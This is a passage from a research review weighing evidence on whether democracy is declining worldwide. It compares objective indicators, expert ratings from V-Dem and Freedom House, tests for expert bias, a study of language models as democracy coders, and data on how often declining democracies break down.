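Since 1992, the Committee to Protect Journalists has recorded journalists jailed or killed for their work. Jailings have increased since about 2000. Murders rose until the early 2000s and have fallen steadily since about 2008. Little and Meng left out deaths in combat and on dangerous assignments, because most of these are probably not attempts by governments to silence the press. They warn that recent jailings may be easier to discover than older ones, which would exaggerate the increase.

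The fall in murders is not necessarily good news. A ruler who controls the courts can jail a critic, while one who does not may have to use violence, so fewer murders could mean that rulers have gained more control. Freedom House gave Russia as an example in its reply to Little and Meng. The Committee recorded 31 killings of journalists there before 2010 and six afterwards, but this drop does not show that the Russian press had become freer, because independent media had by then been driven out of the country.

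### A combined index and its odd results

Little and Meng scaled twelve of their indicators from 0 to 1 and averaged them into one index for each country and year. One indicator is the share of adults with the right to vote. Eight concern elections, including whether the ruling party lost the last one, how large the winner's share was and how long the ruling party has held office. The other three are constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal. They left out the counts of jailed and killed journalists because those records start later and are zero for most countries in most years.

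The world average of this index rose sharply at the end of the Cold War and more slowly after 2000. In 2020 it was almost as high as it had ever been, while the averages from V-Dem and Freedom House had declined modestly. Little and Meng found similarly flat trends when they looked at democracies and autocracies separately. They also checked whether many backsliding countries were cancelling out many democratizing ones, and found that fewer countries had made large moves in either direction in recent decades.

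However, when they weighted countries by population, their own index fell noticeably from about 2018. Without India and China, the weighted trend looked much like the flat trend for countries counted equally.

Knutsen, Marquardt and eight other scholars who work on V-Dem found in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that China had a perfect score of 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. China holds no competitive national elections, so most of the twelve indicators were blank, and it had full marks on the remaining four. When China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, its score dropped to 0.75.

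China has about 18 percent of the world's people, so this change alone would lower the population-weighted index by about 0.045. India's score must also have dropped in 2019, when the party in power since 2014 was re-elected, because a government's victory lowers its country's score. Removing Xi Jinping's term limit was a real loss of restraint on a ruler, but a government's re-election is not a loss of democracy. The fall in the population-weighted index is therefore weak evidence for the much larger fall in V-Dem's ratings.

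Turkey's results are just as strange. Its highest score, 0.95, is for 1980, when the army seized power. Among countries that V-Dem rates at 0.4 or higher for electoral democracy, the index has almost no correlation with V-Dem's scores (0.16).

Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), answered that they had never meant the index to rate individual countries, only to summarise trends. This defence is reasonable within limits, because an index that always overrates China by the same amount can still show whether the world is becoming more or less democratic.

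But the errors need to stay constant, and some of them probably do not. Knutsen and colleagues found that 43 percent of the index's scores lacked at least a quarter of the indicators. The gaps were more common in less democratic countries, and also in countries whose V-Dem scores were falling. A world average that tends to leave out declining countries will understate the decline. (This test uses V-Dem's ratings to decide which countries are declining, so it would not persuade someone who distrusts those ratings.)

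The top score on many of the indicators is also too easy to reach. The DPI rates legislative elections on a seven-step scale, and on the lowest five steps the opposition has no seats. A country gets the top score if its largest party holds less than 75 percent of the seats. A ruling party with 74 percent could change the constitution in many countries, but the election would still get the same score as one in Norway.

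Constitutional rules pose a different problem because they can help a dictatorship survive. Little and Meng themselves point out that autocracies with institutions such as working parties and legislatures last longer than those ruled by one person alone. Meng originally collected the data on constitutional rules to explain how long dictatorships last. A rise in these indicators may therefore mean that autocracies have become better organised. Knutsen and colleagues note that Erdoğan adopted term limits in Turkey as part of concentrating power in the presidency.

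### Whether backsliding must show up in election results

The best argument in Little and Meng relies on election results rather than the index. Leaders weaken courts and the press largely to stay in power. If many more leaders were doing this successfully, governments should be winning elections more often and by larger margins. They are not, so either the attacks have not increased much or they are not working. No one who replied disputed that the election figures were flat, and Little and Meng asked of these leaders, "why are they not staying in power longer?"

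Little and Meng's graph could easily look flat even if governments had become much harder to remove in every country where V-Dem's score for electoral democracy clearly fell. According to Knutsen and colleagues, the score clearly fell in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022 and clearly rose in 11. Suppose the governments of all 32 had halved their chance of losing an election, from a third to a sixth. In a world of 180 countries, the overall rate of losses would fall from about 33 percent to 30 percent, and chance alone typically moves a rate based on 180 elections by three or four points.

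If half the world's governments had halved their chance of losing an election, the rate would have fallen to 25 percent, and the decline would probably have been visible. The election data are therefore good evidence against a worldwide collapse of electoral competition, but weak evidence against a few dozen governments entrenching themselves, which is closer to what V-Dem reports.

This somewhat weakens the case that each year of waiting to build advanced AI leaves noticeably more governments that voters cannot remove. The rate of election losses is a world average, so it is very weak evidence about the few countries likely to build advanced AI.

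How often governments lose elections also depends on how popular they are. If voters have become harder to please, leaders might need to cheat more to win as often as before. Little and Meng raised this possibility in their original article but knew of no evidence for it. Democracy Paradox's *Luis Schiumerini on Incumbency Bias* (2025) offers some, at least for Latin America. Schiumerini, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues that weaker governments and hostility between partisans are making incumbency more of an electoral disadvantage.

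Elections may also be getting harder for governments to win in rich countries. Governing parties lost vote share in all 12 developed Western countries that held national elections in 2024, which The Signal (2025) reports had never happened before. If fair elections have become harder for governments to win, a flat worldwide rate of government losses could hide an increase in unfair elections. This is only a possibility, because one unusual year in rich countries is not a trend and neither source measures cheating.

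Backsliding can also begin with a lost election. Viktor Orbán came to power in Hungary in 2010 by defeating the governing party, and Erdoğan's party did the same in Turkey in 2002. Both elections count in these data as signs of healthy democracy. Panaro's *2024 elections* lists Argentina and the United States among the countries where parties hostile to pluralism have gained power. A party that won fairly and then used AI to make itself unbeatable would look democratic on this measure until the next election, when it would be too late to vote it out.

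### Subtler methods and lost liberties

Leaders may have switched to methods that are harder to count, as Bermeo's account of executive aggrandizement suggests. Little and Meng cite supporting research by the political scientist Milan Svolik, which found that executive takeovers, as opposed to military coups, caused about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and about 90 percent in more recent years.

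Little and Meng accept that leaders may have changed their methods but doubt that this explains the gap between the ratings and the counts. If leaders now avoid open abuses because the penalties have risen, there should be less undemocratic behaviour overall. They also see little sign that the penalties have risen, since international support for democracy has weakened. If leaders have instead become better at subtle abuses, they should be winning more elections. Better communications and more media attention should also make subtle abuses harder to hide.

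The argument about penalties is weaker than it looks, because a penalty for stuffing ballot boxes does not deter a leader from giving a television licence to a friend. If subtle methods have become easier, perhaps because leaders can copy one another's laws, total abuse could rise even while open abuse falls. Little and Meng would answer that these leaders should then win more often, but that reply depends on the election results, which are limited evidence.

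Knutsen and colleagues add that counts can become less accurate over time, just as experts can. One test for election fraud examines the digits in reported vote totals, because officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Once researchers publicised the test, officials could learn to invent more convincing numbers. Similarly, leaders who know that observers watch for banned parties and stuffed ballot boxes have good reason to avoid both.

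They also deny that agreement between observers makes a measure good. Everyone could agree on which countries have "democratic" in their official names, but a measure based on those names would count North Korea as a democracy. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, similarly distinguishes whether the people measuring are detached, whether their method is reliable, and whether the result captures the thing itself. Counting lost elections does well on detachment, but whether it captures democracy depends on what one thinks democracy is.

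Even counting takes some judgment. When two NELDA researchers coded the same elections independently, they agreed 83 percent of the time on average, and only 58 percent on the hardest question. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between objective and subjective measures. Little and Meng reply that V-Dem's own codebook separates factual variables from those that experts rate, and that its statistical model allows for error only in the ratings. Little and Meng have the stronger argument, because deciding who won an election sometimes takes judgment, but much less than deciding whether it was fair.

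Freedom House defended its ratings mainly by arguing that democracy involves more than elections. Its own data are surprisingly consistent with Little and Meng's findings, since its scores for the electoral process have hardly changed and even improved slightly between 2006 and 2015. Its ratings fell mainly on civil liberties, as V-Dem's did.

Much of the dispute is therefore about which parts of democracy to include. Little and Meng examined only one civil liberty, press freedom, and measured it only by arrests and killings of journalists. Freedom House uses Nicaragua to show what this leaves out. Two journalists had been murdered there since 1993, and two were in prison when Freedom House wrote its reply. But in 2021 alone, the government also oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets and seized newspapers' ink and paper, which these counts don't capture.

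Freedom House also argues that attacks on civil liberties do damage even when they fail to keep a leader in power. In Brazil, for example, violence followed Jair Bolsonaro's loss in the 2022 election. Such attacks can come years before elections become less competitive, in which case the election counts would show the decline late.

### Predicting expert ratings from observable facts

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the detail of expert ratings with the reliability of counts. They asked what scores experts would give countries today if they still applied twentieth-century standards. One of the four researchers, Skaaning, had previously criticised the idea of a third wave of autocratization.

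They first gathered 26 observable facts about each country, such as the vote shares of the largest parties, the number of elections held in a row and whether the government had changed hands. They then used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and averages their answers. Each tree sorts countries through a series of simple questions, such as whether the two largest parties together won more than 60 percent of the vote, and gives each country a predicted score.

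The researchers trained the program only on years before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding, so it learned how experts of that period turned such facts into democracy scores. They then gave it the facts for 2000 to 2022 and compared its predictions with the scores each index published. If experts became stricter after 1999, that could not have lowered the predictions, because the program used no expert scores from those years.

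The table shows their results for three indices, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged across 167 countries.

| Index | Published peak | Latest published score | Predicted peak | Predicted score in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's electoral index | 0.531 in 2012 | 0.494 in 2022 | 0.553 in 2017 | 0.542 |
| Polity | 0.710 in 2015 | 0.705 in 2018 | 0.710 in 2016 | 0.688 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 in 2005 | 0.526 in 2022 | 0.652 in 2017 | 0.641 |

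The predicted V-Dem scores start to fall in 2018, five years later than V-Dem's published scores, and their average falls by only 0.011, or about 2 percent, compared with 0.037, or 7 percent, for the published average. Weitzel and colleagues stress that the predicted decline is within their margin of error. They count it as support for the view that democracy has declined, but suggest that "stasis" may describe the period better. Levitsky and Way, in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, similarly argue that people who reported a decline early on mistook the end of democracy's expansion for a retreat.

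The comparison depends heavily on the starting year. Since 2017, the predicted score has fallen about 40 percent as much as V-Dem's published score, so a fair part of the recent decline seems to show up in observable events. Since 2012, however, the predicted score has risen slightly while the published score has fallen, so the evidence for the early years of the decline comes almost entirely from experts' judgment.

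Much of the gap probably comes from ten countries that score much higher with the program than with V-Dem's experts, including Hungary, India, Thailand and Turkey. These are some of the best-known cases of backsliding, and bad press may have led experts to score them too low. It is at least as likely that the program misses real backsliding, since several of these countries' governments have weakened courts and the media while still holding multiparty elections.

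The program had learned from a century in which democracy mostly spread, so Weitzel and colleagues checked whether it could predict a decline. When they trained it on earlier periods of growth, it correctly predicted the declines between the world wars and in the 1970s. Moving the cut-off from 2000 to 2005 or 2010 made almost no difference, and neither did removing the most influential facts one at a time.

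The earlier declines were an easier test, though, because when an army takes over and cancels elections, the change appears at once in the facts the program uses. Government pressure on judges and broadcasters may not appear there until the next election, if at all. The method removes the risk that experts' standards have changed, but it assumes that the link between observable facts and real democracy has stayed the same since the twentieth century. Weitzel and colleagues defend this assumption with Little and Meng's argument that serious attacks on the press should help the ruling party win votes. If that argument fails, both studies understate the decline in the same way.

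In *Measuring electoral democracy with observables* (2026), the same four researchers describe the method at length and recommend it as cheap, easy to update and less open to biases such as a rater's view of the ruler's ideology. These are good reasons to use it alongside expert ratings, but they do not establish which of the two is closer to the truth when they disagree.

Freedom House does worst in the comparison. Its scores have fallen since 2005, while the predictions kept rising until 2017, and the gap exceeds the margin of error. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. By the 2023 edition it had 128. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that these changes altered how it turned facts into scores, and conclude that its scores are probably not a reliable guide to change over time.

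This casts some doubt on the run of twenty consecutive years of decline that began in 2006. New questions and new analysts could produce a drop in the first year or two, but they are a less convincing explanation for two decades of losses, unless standards kept tightening as the staff grew.

### Evidence since 2021

Little and Meng's series end between 2018 and 2021, and Weitzel and colleagues' predictions end in 2022. Most of the decline in V-Dem's average across countries had already happened by then, so the missing years are unlikely to reverse the finding for the typical country. They matter much more for the powerful countries, since V-Dem's rating of the United States fell sharply in 2025.

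Some later counts look worse. A losing candidate or party rejected the result in almost 20 percent of elections between 2020 and 2024, according to International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2024* (2024). Average turnout had also fallen by 10 percentage points in 15 years. Little and Meng's index includes neither figure, although their definition of democracy requires losers to accept defeat.

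The figure for rejected results counts both governments that refuse to leave office and oppositions that protest against fraud. A president who loses a fair election and stays in office has ended democracy on Przeworski's definition, but an opposition that rejects a rigged count may be defending it. To judge whether governments are becoming harder to remove, it would be more useful to know how often the losers who rejected the result were already in power.

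## Tests of whether the experts are biased

A rater who is always too harsh on Peru makes Peru look less democratic than it is, but does not make it look as if it is declining. A false decline appears only if the rater's standards change over time, and it appears in the world average only if many raters' standards change in the same direction. Little and Meng suspect that this has happened, because experts have spent more than a decade reading that democracy is in trouble. Their hypothesis comes down to a simple sum:

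measured change = real change + change in the shared bias

If democracy in the average country had stayed at 0.50 between 2012 and 2022, but experts had gone from rating it 0.02 too high to rating it 0.02 too low, the published average would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.48. That is about as large as the fall V-Dem reports when it weights countries equally. This could happen even if every expert were honest and only slightly wrong about each country.

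The shared bias could have changed for several reasons. Phones and social media have made abuses easier to discover, so experts may hear about more of them even where governments behave no worse. Experts may also judge the same abuse more harshly than they used to. Weitzel and colleagues found that the phrase "democratic backsliding" became more common in books around 2010, shortly before V-Dem's country average peaked in 2012. The timing fits the hypothesis that the bias changed, but people would also write more about backsliding if there were more of it.

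### What V-Dem's model can correct

Two experts who know exactly the same facts about a country can still give it different scores. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2025), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain how V-Dem handles this. Their model assumes that each expert perceives the real situation imperfectly:

perception = true value + error

Each expert then turns that perception into a score using personal cut-offs. On a question scored from 0 to 4, a lenient expert might give a 3 to any country above 0.5 on the underlying scale, while a strict one gives a 3 only above 1.0. The lenient expert would give a country at 0.8 a 3 and the strict one would give it a 2, even though they agree about the country. The model estimates each expert's cut-offs by comparing how different experts score the same cases, and adjusts for them. It also gives less weight to experts whose typical errors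 it estimates to be large.

Most experts rate only one country, which makes it hard to compare an expert on Peru with an expert on Hungary. V-Dem therefore has some experts rate a second country. Since 2016 it has also given experts short descriptions of imaginary countries, which they can score without local knowledge.

All of these corrections rely on differences between experts. If the news lowers every expert's perception by the same amount, no expert stands out as harsh, and the formula becomes:

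perception = (true value + shared shift) + error

The ratings contain information only about the sum in brackets, and V-Dem publishes its estimate of that sum as the true value. More experts would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model probably could not adjust if all the experts on a country became stricter together. If only one expert in five did so, the effect would be small, because the model would treat that expert as less reliable.

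Turnover among the experts could also cause ratings to drift. V-Dem's first group of experts rated the years up to 2012, and some of them then left. Pemstein and colleagues were concerned that the replacements, who rated only recent years, might compare a country with its own recent past instead of with the whole period since 1900. V-Dem's country average peaked in the year the first group finished, which lends this concern a little support. However, V-Dem adjusts for differences between the two groups, and a single change of experts would not produce a decade-long decline. Since 2020, new recruits have also had to rate selected dates going back to 1900.

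V-Dem could test for drift more directly by asking the same experts to rate the same descriptions of imaginary countries every few years. Since the descriptions would stay the same, lower scores would mean that the experts' standards had risen.

### Looking for drift in past ratings

Knutsen and colleagues instead looked for signs of drift in V-Dem's existing ratings. They reasoned that if experts everywhere had become gloomier, nearly every country would appear to decline a little. But more than 100 countries showed no clear change in electoral democracy between 2012 and 2022. This is good evidence against a large shift that affected all countries, but weaker evidence against a small one, because a drop of about 0.03 often falls within a single country's margin of error.

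Another test was whether experts had gone back and lowered their old scores, which V-Dem allows. Experts who had become stricter might decide that they had been too generous in the past. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had changed any earlier score since 2019, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic.

This result does little to rule out the bias that Little and Meng describe. The bias creates a false decline when experts apply a stricter standard to the current year but leave their old scores alone, and almost all of the experts left their old scores alone. An expert who became stricter and lowered all the old scores to match would create no false decline, because every year would drop together.

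Another test was whether countries' scores had started to move in step. Knutsen and colleagues measured how much one-year changes varied between countries and found that, if anything, the changes vary more now than in the past. But subtracting the same amount from every country's score would not affect that variation. It would affect only the average yearly change, and a shared shift of 0.04 over ten years would alter that average by 0.004, which is too small to notice in a graph of yearly changes.

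Little and Meng welcomed these tests but replied that none directly examines a bias that all experts share and that changes over time. They also quote the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who complain that only the experts know which events led to their scores, so nobody else can check them. In *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, Levitsky and Way cite Ukraine, which V-Dem rated as declining under a new government that held fairly free elections, allowed varied media and arrested no opposition leaders. Levitsky and Way could only guess why. V-Dem could make such cases much easier to judge by having experts write down the main event behind each change of score.

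### The 2025 survey experiment

The most direct test so far is *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), which added a short optional survey to V-Dem's 2024 round of ratings. It was completed by 334 experts, about 20 percent of those eligible. The researchers registered most of their analyses in advance, which left them less room to choose a convenient result afterwards.

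The survey asked experts how democracy had changed over the past decade, both worldwide and in their own main country. They chose from five answers, scored from 0 (declined substantially) to 1 (increased substantially). Of the experts, 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide, and 68 percent expected it to decline further over the next decade. Those who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country.

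This link could arise without any bias, since experts who watch their own country decline may assume that others are declining too. The survey therefore randomized the order of the questions, so that about half the experts answered the one about the world first and would have global decline in mind when they judged their own country. It also asked whether restaurants in the expert's country had improved, to test whether the experts' pessimism extended to an unrelated subject.

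| Average answer about the expert's own country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Trend in restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

When experts thought about the world first, they became significantly more pessimistic about restaurants, but the drop in their ratings of democracy was small enough to be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their view of the world from affecting their judgment of the subject they know best.

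The experiment is less reassuring than that. A drop of 0.04 would result if about one expert in six chose the next answer down, and the confidence interval includes a drop more than twice as large. The researchers calculate that a survey of this size would detect a true effect of 0.05 only about a third of the time. The difference between the effects on restaurants and on democracy could also be chance, so the experiment does not establish that experts protect their professional judgments better than their opinions about food.

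One less prominent result points towards bias. Among experts who answered the question about the world first, opinions about the world and about their own country were nearly twice as closely linked as among the other experts. The difference missed the significance threshold set in advance, but it is in the direction Little and Meng would predict.

The prompt was also mild. Little and Meng are concerned about the effect of a decade of bad news, but the experiment only reminded people of something nearly all of them already believed. Both groups had read the same news for years, so if it had made both stricter, comparing them would not show it. Marquardt and colleagues credit Meng with raising this problem, and reply that the prompt was strong enough to change answers about restaurants.

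The experts were volunteers, though they had recorded a similar amount of decline to the other V-Dem experts. The researchers all have ties to V-Dem, and several helped write its reply to Little and Meng. But they consulted both critics on the design, and Little helped them decide which V-Dem questions were vague enough to be most at risk of bias.

### How pessimism relates to the scores

Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with the scores they had given V-Dem, because an opinion given in a five-minute survey may differ from a rating. For each question used in the Liberal Democracy Index, the researchers calculated how far an expert's score had moved between 2012 and 2023, as a share of the question's range. The average change was −0.03.

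Pessimistic experts recorded more decline. After allowing for differences between countries and questions, an expert who thought world democracy had declined substantially recorded a change 0.09 lower than one who thought it had increased substantially. The gap was 0.12 on the eight questions most at risk of bias. It was larger, at 0.16, when experts were compared by their opinions about their own country, as one would hope if they rely mainly on local knowledge.

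The researchers then simulated groups of experts with different outlooks. A group as pessimistic as the real one typically recorded a change of −0.03, and an equally optimistic group recorded +0.04. Marquardt and colleagues describe this difference as minor, which is true for any single score because differences between countries and questions matter far more.

But the average decline is minor too. On these figures, experts who thought world democracy had stayed about the same, halfway between the two groups, would have recorded almost no decline. If the link between pessimism and scores were entirely due to bias, bias could account for nearly all of the measured decline.

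That is an extreme assumption, because part of the link probably comes from experts who noticed real decline in their own country and drew conclusions about the world. It also treats "stayed the same" as the unbiased answer. If world democracy has declined slightly, the unbiased answer is 0.25 on the survey's scale. The experts' average of 0.18 would then be only a little too pessimistic, and this excess pessimism would explain about 0.006 of the 0.03, or a fifth.

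The estimate ranges from a fifth to nearly all, depending on whether one already believes the decline is real. It also covers only the bias that comes with pessimism about the world. The survey might not detect experts whose standards had risen for another reason, such as better information about abuses.

### American experts and their forecasts

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists founded in 2017 to monitor threats to American democracy, regularly surveys political scientists at universities in the United States. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) used these surveys to look for bias among the experts. Most of the research team belong to Bright Line Watch, and the team admits that if experts are too alarmed, "we might be a part of it".

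The first test was whether the most worried experts were the most likely to take part. Experts who answered many surveys rated American democracy no lower than those who answered only one or two. Heavy exposure to alarming posts did not seem to matter much either. In October 2022, experts who did not use Twitter gave American democracy an average rating of 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 68 among those who used Twitter but did not often post about democracy, and 66 among those who posted about democracy every week.

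A 2023 survey tested V-Dem's choice of experts. V-Dem had invited 60 of the 544 political scientists who responded to rate countries. On average, those 60 rated 12 of 13 countries, including India and the United States, higher than the other respondents did, and rated only Turkey lower. Respondents who were willing to work for V-Dem also rated all 13 countries higher than those who were not. This is fairly strong evidence that V-Dem does not recruit unusual pessimists, though few of the 60 were rating the country they knew best.

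These comparisons are all between experts, so, like V-Dem's model, they might miss a shift that affected the whole profession. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their comparison of experts with the general public comes closer to detecting such a shift. Experts rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did, and the gap was widest in mid-2023. If experts had become stricter since 2017 while the public had not, the gap should have narrowed. However, the public reads the news too, so both groups could have become gloomier together.

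Forecasts are easier to check than ratings, because the predicted events either happen or don't. Little worked with Bright Line Watch on *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, which examines its experts' predictions about 69 events that would be bad for American democracy, such as election disputes leading to more than ten deaths. The experts gave these events an average probability of about 45 percent, but only 22 percent of them happened. The error was larger in October 2024, when the average forecast was 44 percent and only 11 percent of the events happened.

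The experts were much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The median expert gave 40 events less than an even chance, and only one of them happened. Of the 16 events given more than a 75 percent chance, 13 happened. Specialists in American politics made the best forecasts, which supports V-Dem's policy of using country experts. But even they overestimated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points.

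Pessimistic forecasters also gave lower ratings to the then-current state of American democracy. The average rating across all experts was 65 out of 100, compared with 70 among those whose forecasts were neither too gloomy nor too hopeful. That gap of five points out of 100 is slightly larger than the entire fall in V-Dem's country average. But a gap between experts would produce a false decline over time only if pessimism had become more common. Little could not test for that, because the questions changed between surveys.

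These results are a good reason to discount experts' predictions that democracy will keep declining, and the case for building AI sooner depends on those predictions. Sixty-eight percent of V-Dem's experts expect further decline, but their profession, at least in the United States, has rated bad events about twice as likely as they turned out to be. The experts' ratings of the past deserve more trust, because it is easier to tell whether a newspaper has closed than to predict whether one will.

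### Language models as raters

An AI system could in principle apply the same standard to every country and every year, and do so cheaply. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) gave two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1, 53 of V-Dem's questions on 171 countries for the year 2023. They used V-Dem's wording and spent less than €150.

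Both models roughly reproduced the experts' pattern of answers, with average correlations of 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama-3.1. But GPT-4o's scores were lower than the experts' by 0.28 points on average, on scales that mostly run from 0 to 3 or 4, and Llama-3.1's were higher by 0.5. These were not scattered errors. GPT-4o was too low in about 80 percent of countries, and Llama-3.1 was too high in 97 percent. ("Too low" here means lower than V-Dem's experts, who may be wrong themselves.)

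Both models matched the experts almost perfectly where the experts agreed with one another, and differed from them most where the experts disagreed. Language models are therefore least useful for countries that are hard to score, where a second opinion would help most. Averaging the two models brought the scores to within about 0.1 of the experts', but only because their errors happened to be in opposite directions. Weidmann and colleagues warn that nobody can know in advance which way a given model will be biased.

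The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether the experts' standards have changed. It would be worth having one model rate every year since 2000 and comparing the trend with V-Dem's, though a model trained on recent writing about democracy may share any pessimistic bias the experts have. Both models in the study also date from 2024, and newer ones may have different biases.

### How much of the decline bias could explain

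Weitzel and colleagues predicted electoral democracy scores from observable facts, and the average predicted score did not fall between 2012 and 2022. This gives another rough limit on the effect of bias, which could in principle explain all of the published fall.

The predictions also fell from 2017 on, so bias can explain at most about 60 percent of the later decline, and probably less, since the predictions miss some real backsliding. For the average country, bias may well explain most of the small decline before 2017 and about 20 to 60 percent of the decline from 2017 to 2022.

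Expert bias could also hide some decline. Most of V-Dem's experts live in the countries they rate, and Crasnow notes that V-Dem keeps their names secret because some governments might punish them for unfavourable scores. An expert who does not fully trust V-Dem to protect their identity may rate the government more leniently as it becomes more dangerous.

Shared bias is a much weaker explanation for the larger falls. If every expert became stricter by 0.04, every average would drop by 0.04, however V-Dem weighted the countries. That would explain the whole fall in the Liberal Democracy Index with countries counted equally, but only about a third of the 0.12 fall weighted by population and less than a fifth of the roughly 0.22 fall weighted by GDP. It would also explain little of the 0.18 drop that V-Dem recorded for the United States in 2025.

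Expert bias could explain those falls only if experts had become much stricter about a few large countries than about the rest. This is possible, because India and the United States get far more news coverage than Timor-Leste. None of the tests so far rules it out, and this kind of bias would distort the debate on AI the most, because a few powerful countries matter more in that debate than the world average.

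## Histories of single countries: how far declines go and how often they reverse

A small fall in the world average could come from a few democracies collapsing for good, or from many that decline and then recover. The difference matters a great deal for lock-in. A country that loses its democracy for five years would pass on bad institutions only if advanced AI arrived during those years, while a country that loses it for fifty is a danger almost whenever AI arrives. To tell these possibilities apart, we have to look at what happened in individual countries after their decline began.

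Some political scientists who have studied the histories of individual countries find that democracies rarely collapse, while others find that about four out of five declining democracies do. Both findings can be true, because many democracies never enter a serious decline.

### Why most democracies have survived

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way have been the most prominent defenders of democracy's resilience since 2015, when they called the democratic recession a myth. In a 2024 article, they argue that the 1990s set expectations too high. By then, democracy had reached nearly every country with the conditions that usually support it, such as a developed economy and a large middle class. It had also reached countries with almost none of them, including Albania, Benin and Mali. By 2010, few of the remaining autocracies looked likely to democratize, and many democracies looked likely to fail.

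Some failures were therefore to be expected. Observers had also labelled countries such as Russia and Cambodia "transitional" democracies, so when these countries settled into dictatorship, it looked like democratic decline even though they had never really been democracies.

In the version of V-Dem's data that Levitsky and Way used, the number of democracies fell from 96 in 2017 to 90 in 2022, but there were only 44 in 1986. Half of the world's countries were democracies in 2022, compared with 22 percent in 1973. In the latest count, 87 of 179 countries are democracies, which is nearly the same share as in 2022.

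Levitsky and Way give two reasons for this resilience. The first is wealth. A rich economy gives many people and organisations money and influence of their own, which makes it hard for a leader to monopolise power. Excluding oil states, 53 countries were high-income by the World Bank's classification, and Freedom House rated all of them Free in 2022 except Hungary and Singapore. The number of such countries has more than doubled since 1987, so more democracies now have this protection.

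The second reason is that many would-be autocrats are weak. In poor countries with feeble governments, a ruler may lack a disciplined party or a police force that obeys orders. Ukraine's president Petro Poroshenko tried to declare martial law in 2018, apparently to delay an election. Even his allies objected, the election went ahead, and he lost badly. This kind of resilience is less reassuring than the first, because it would disappear if weak rulers gained the means to govern effectively.

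"Why Democracies Survive" (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) also argues that breakdowns happen mostly in poor and young democracies, and that rich, long-established ones hardly ever collapse. The political scientist Daniel Treisman likewise finds the danger of collapse low in rich, long-established democracies. In a working paper, Kaufman (2025) cites Treisman's figures showing that the share of countries that are liberal democracies has fallen from 24 to 19 percent since 2010, but the share that are democracies of any kind is still close to its record high.

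Kaufman accepts that the number of outright collapses is far from catastrophic, but objects that counting only collapses leaves out a much larger number of declines that stop short of one. A country can lose independent courts and much of its free press and still count in these figures as a surviving democracy.

Rich democracies have also faced few severe tests, the largest of which is now taking place in the United States. Most have never had a government that seriously tried to dismantle the democratic system, so their survival is weak evidence of what would happen if one did.

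### Why most declining democracies break down

In a January 2025 policy brief, the V-Dem Institute counts 99 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023 that began in democracies. About 80 percent of such episodes have ended in breakdown, meaning that the country became an autocracy by V-Dem's definition. Of the 64 episodes since 1994, 49 have a known outcome, and 41 of those (84 percent) ended in breakdown.

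Breakdowns are a little less common among the declines now under way. Nord and colleagues (2026) found that 28 of the 44 autocratizing countries were democracies when their decline began. Fifteen of the 28 have become autocracies, including Georgia and Mexico. But eight of the 13 that are still democracies were first classified as autocratizing only in the last two years, so their declines may have much further to go.

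The record is worse for countries that start to decline soon after democratizing, which V-Dem calls "Bell-turns". Of the 20 current Bell-turns, 14 were once democracies and only four still are. Burkina Faso and Niger ended up under military rule, and El Salvador under a president who has abolished presidential term limits.

Democracies can be resilient overall but fragile once a serious decline begins. Suppose that 20 out of 100 democracies begin a serious decline and 16 of them break down. Levitsky and Way would point to the 84 that survived, while V-Dem would report that 80 percent of declining democracies broke down. The real figures follow this general pattern, as 54 percent of today's democracies have had no episode of autocratization since 1994.

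The breakdown rate overstates the danger to a democracy that has only just begun to slip, because V-Dem's count leaves out declines that stop before reaching its 0.1 threshold. A fall of 0.1 can also turn a country just above the line between democracy and autocracy into an autocracy, while Denmark could fall that far several times and still be a democracy.

The number of breakdowns also depends on where V-Dem draws the line between democracy and autocracy. Levitsky and Way criticize V-Dem for putting Malaysia, Nigeria and Serbia in the same category as Cambodia and Egypt, although Malaysia has changed governments three times since 2018. V-Dem now classifies Malaysia and Nigeria as democracies, but only narrowly. If some "electoral autocracies" still hold elections that the government can lose, then some of the 41 breakdowns were less final than the word "breakdown" suggests.

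V-Dem agrees with Levitsky and Way on most of what happened in Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro, but they label it differently. V-Dem counts it as an episode of autocratization because Brazil's democracy score fell a long way. Levitsky and Way treat it as an example of a leader with autocratic ambitions who failed to destroy democracy.

Nord and colleagues at V-Dem call the current decline worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude, though its spread is partly due to the larger number of democracies that can now decline. However, V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, also finds that today's declines are much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent, according to Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* (2026). A slow decline is harder to notice, but it gives voters several elections in which to stop it.

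Lindberg's longer history gives some support to both sides. Between 1970 and 2024, 110 countries went through at least one period of democratization, and 60 of them were democracies at the end. That is a large gain on 1970, but nearly half of the countries that moved towards democracy did not end up as democracies.

### How often democracy comes back

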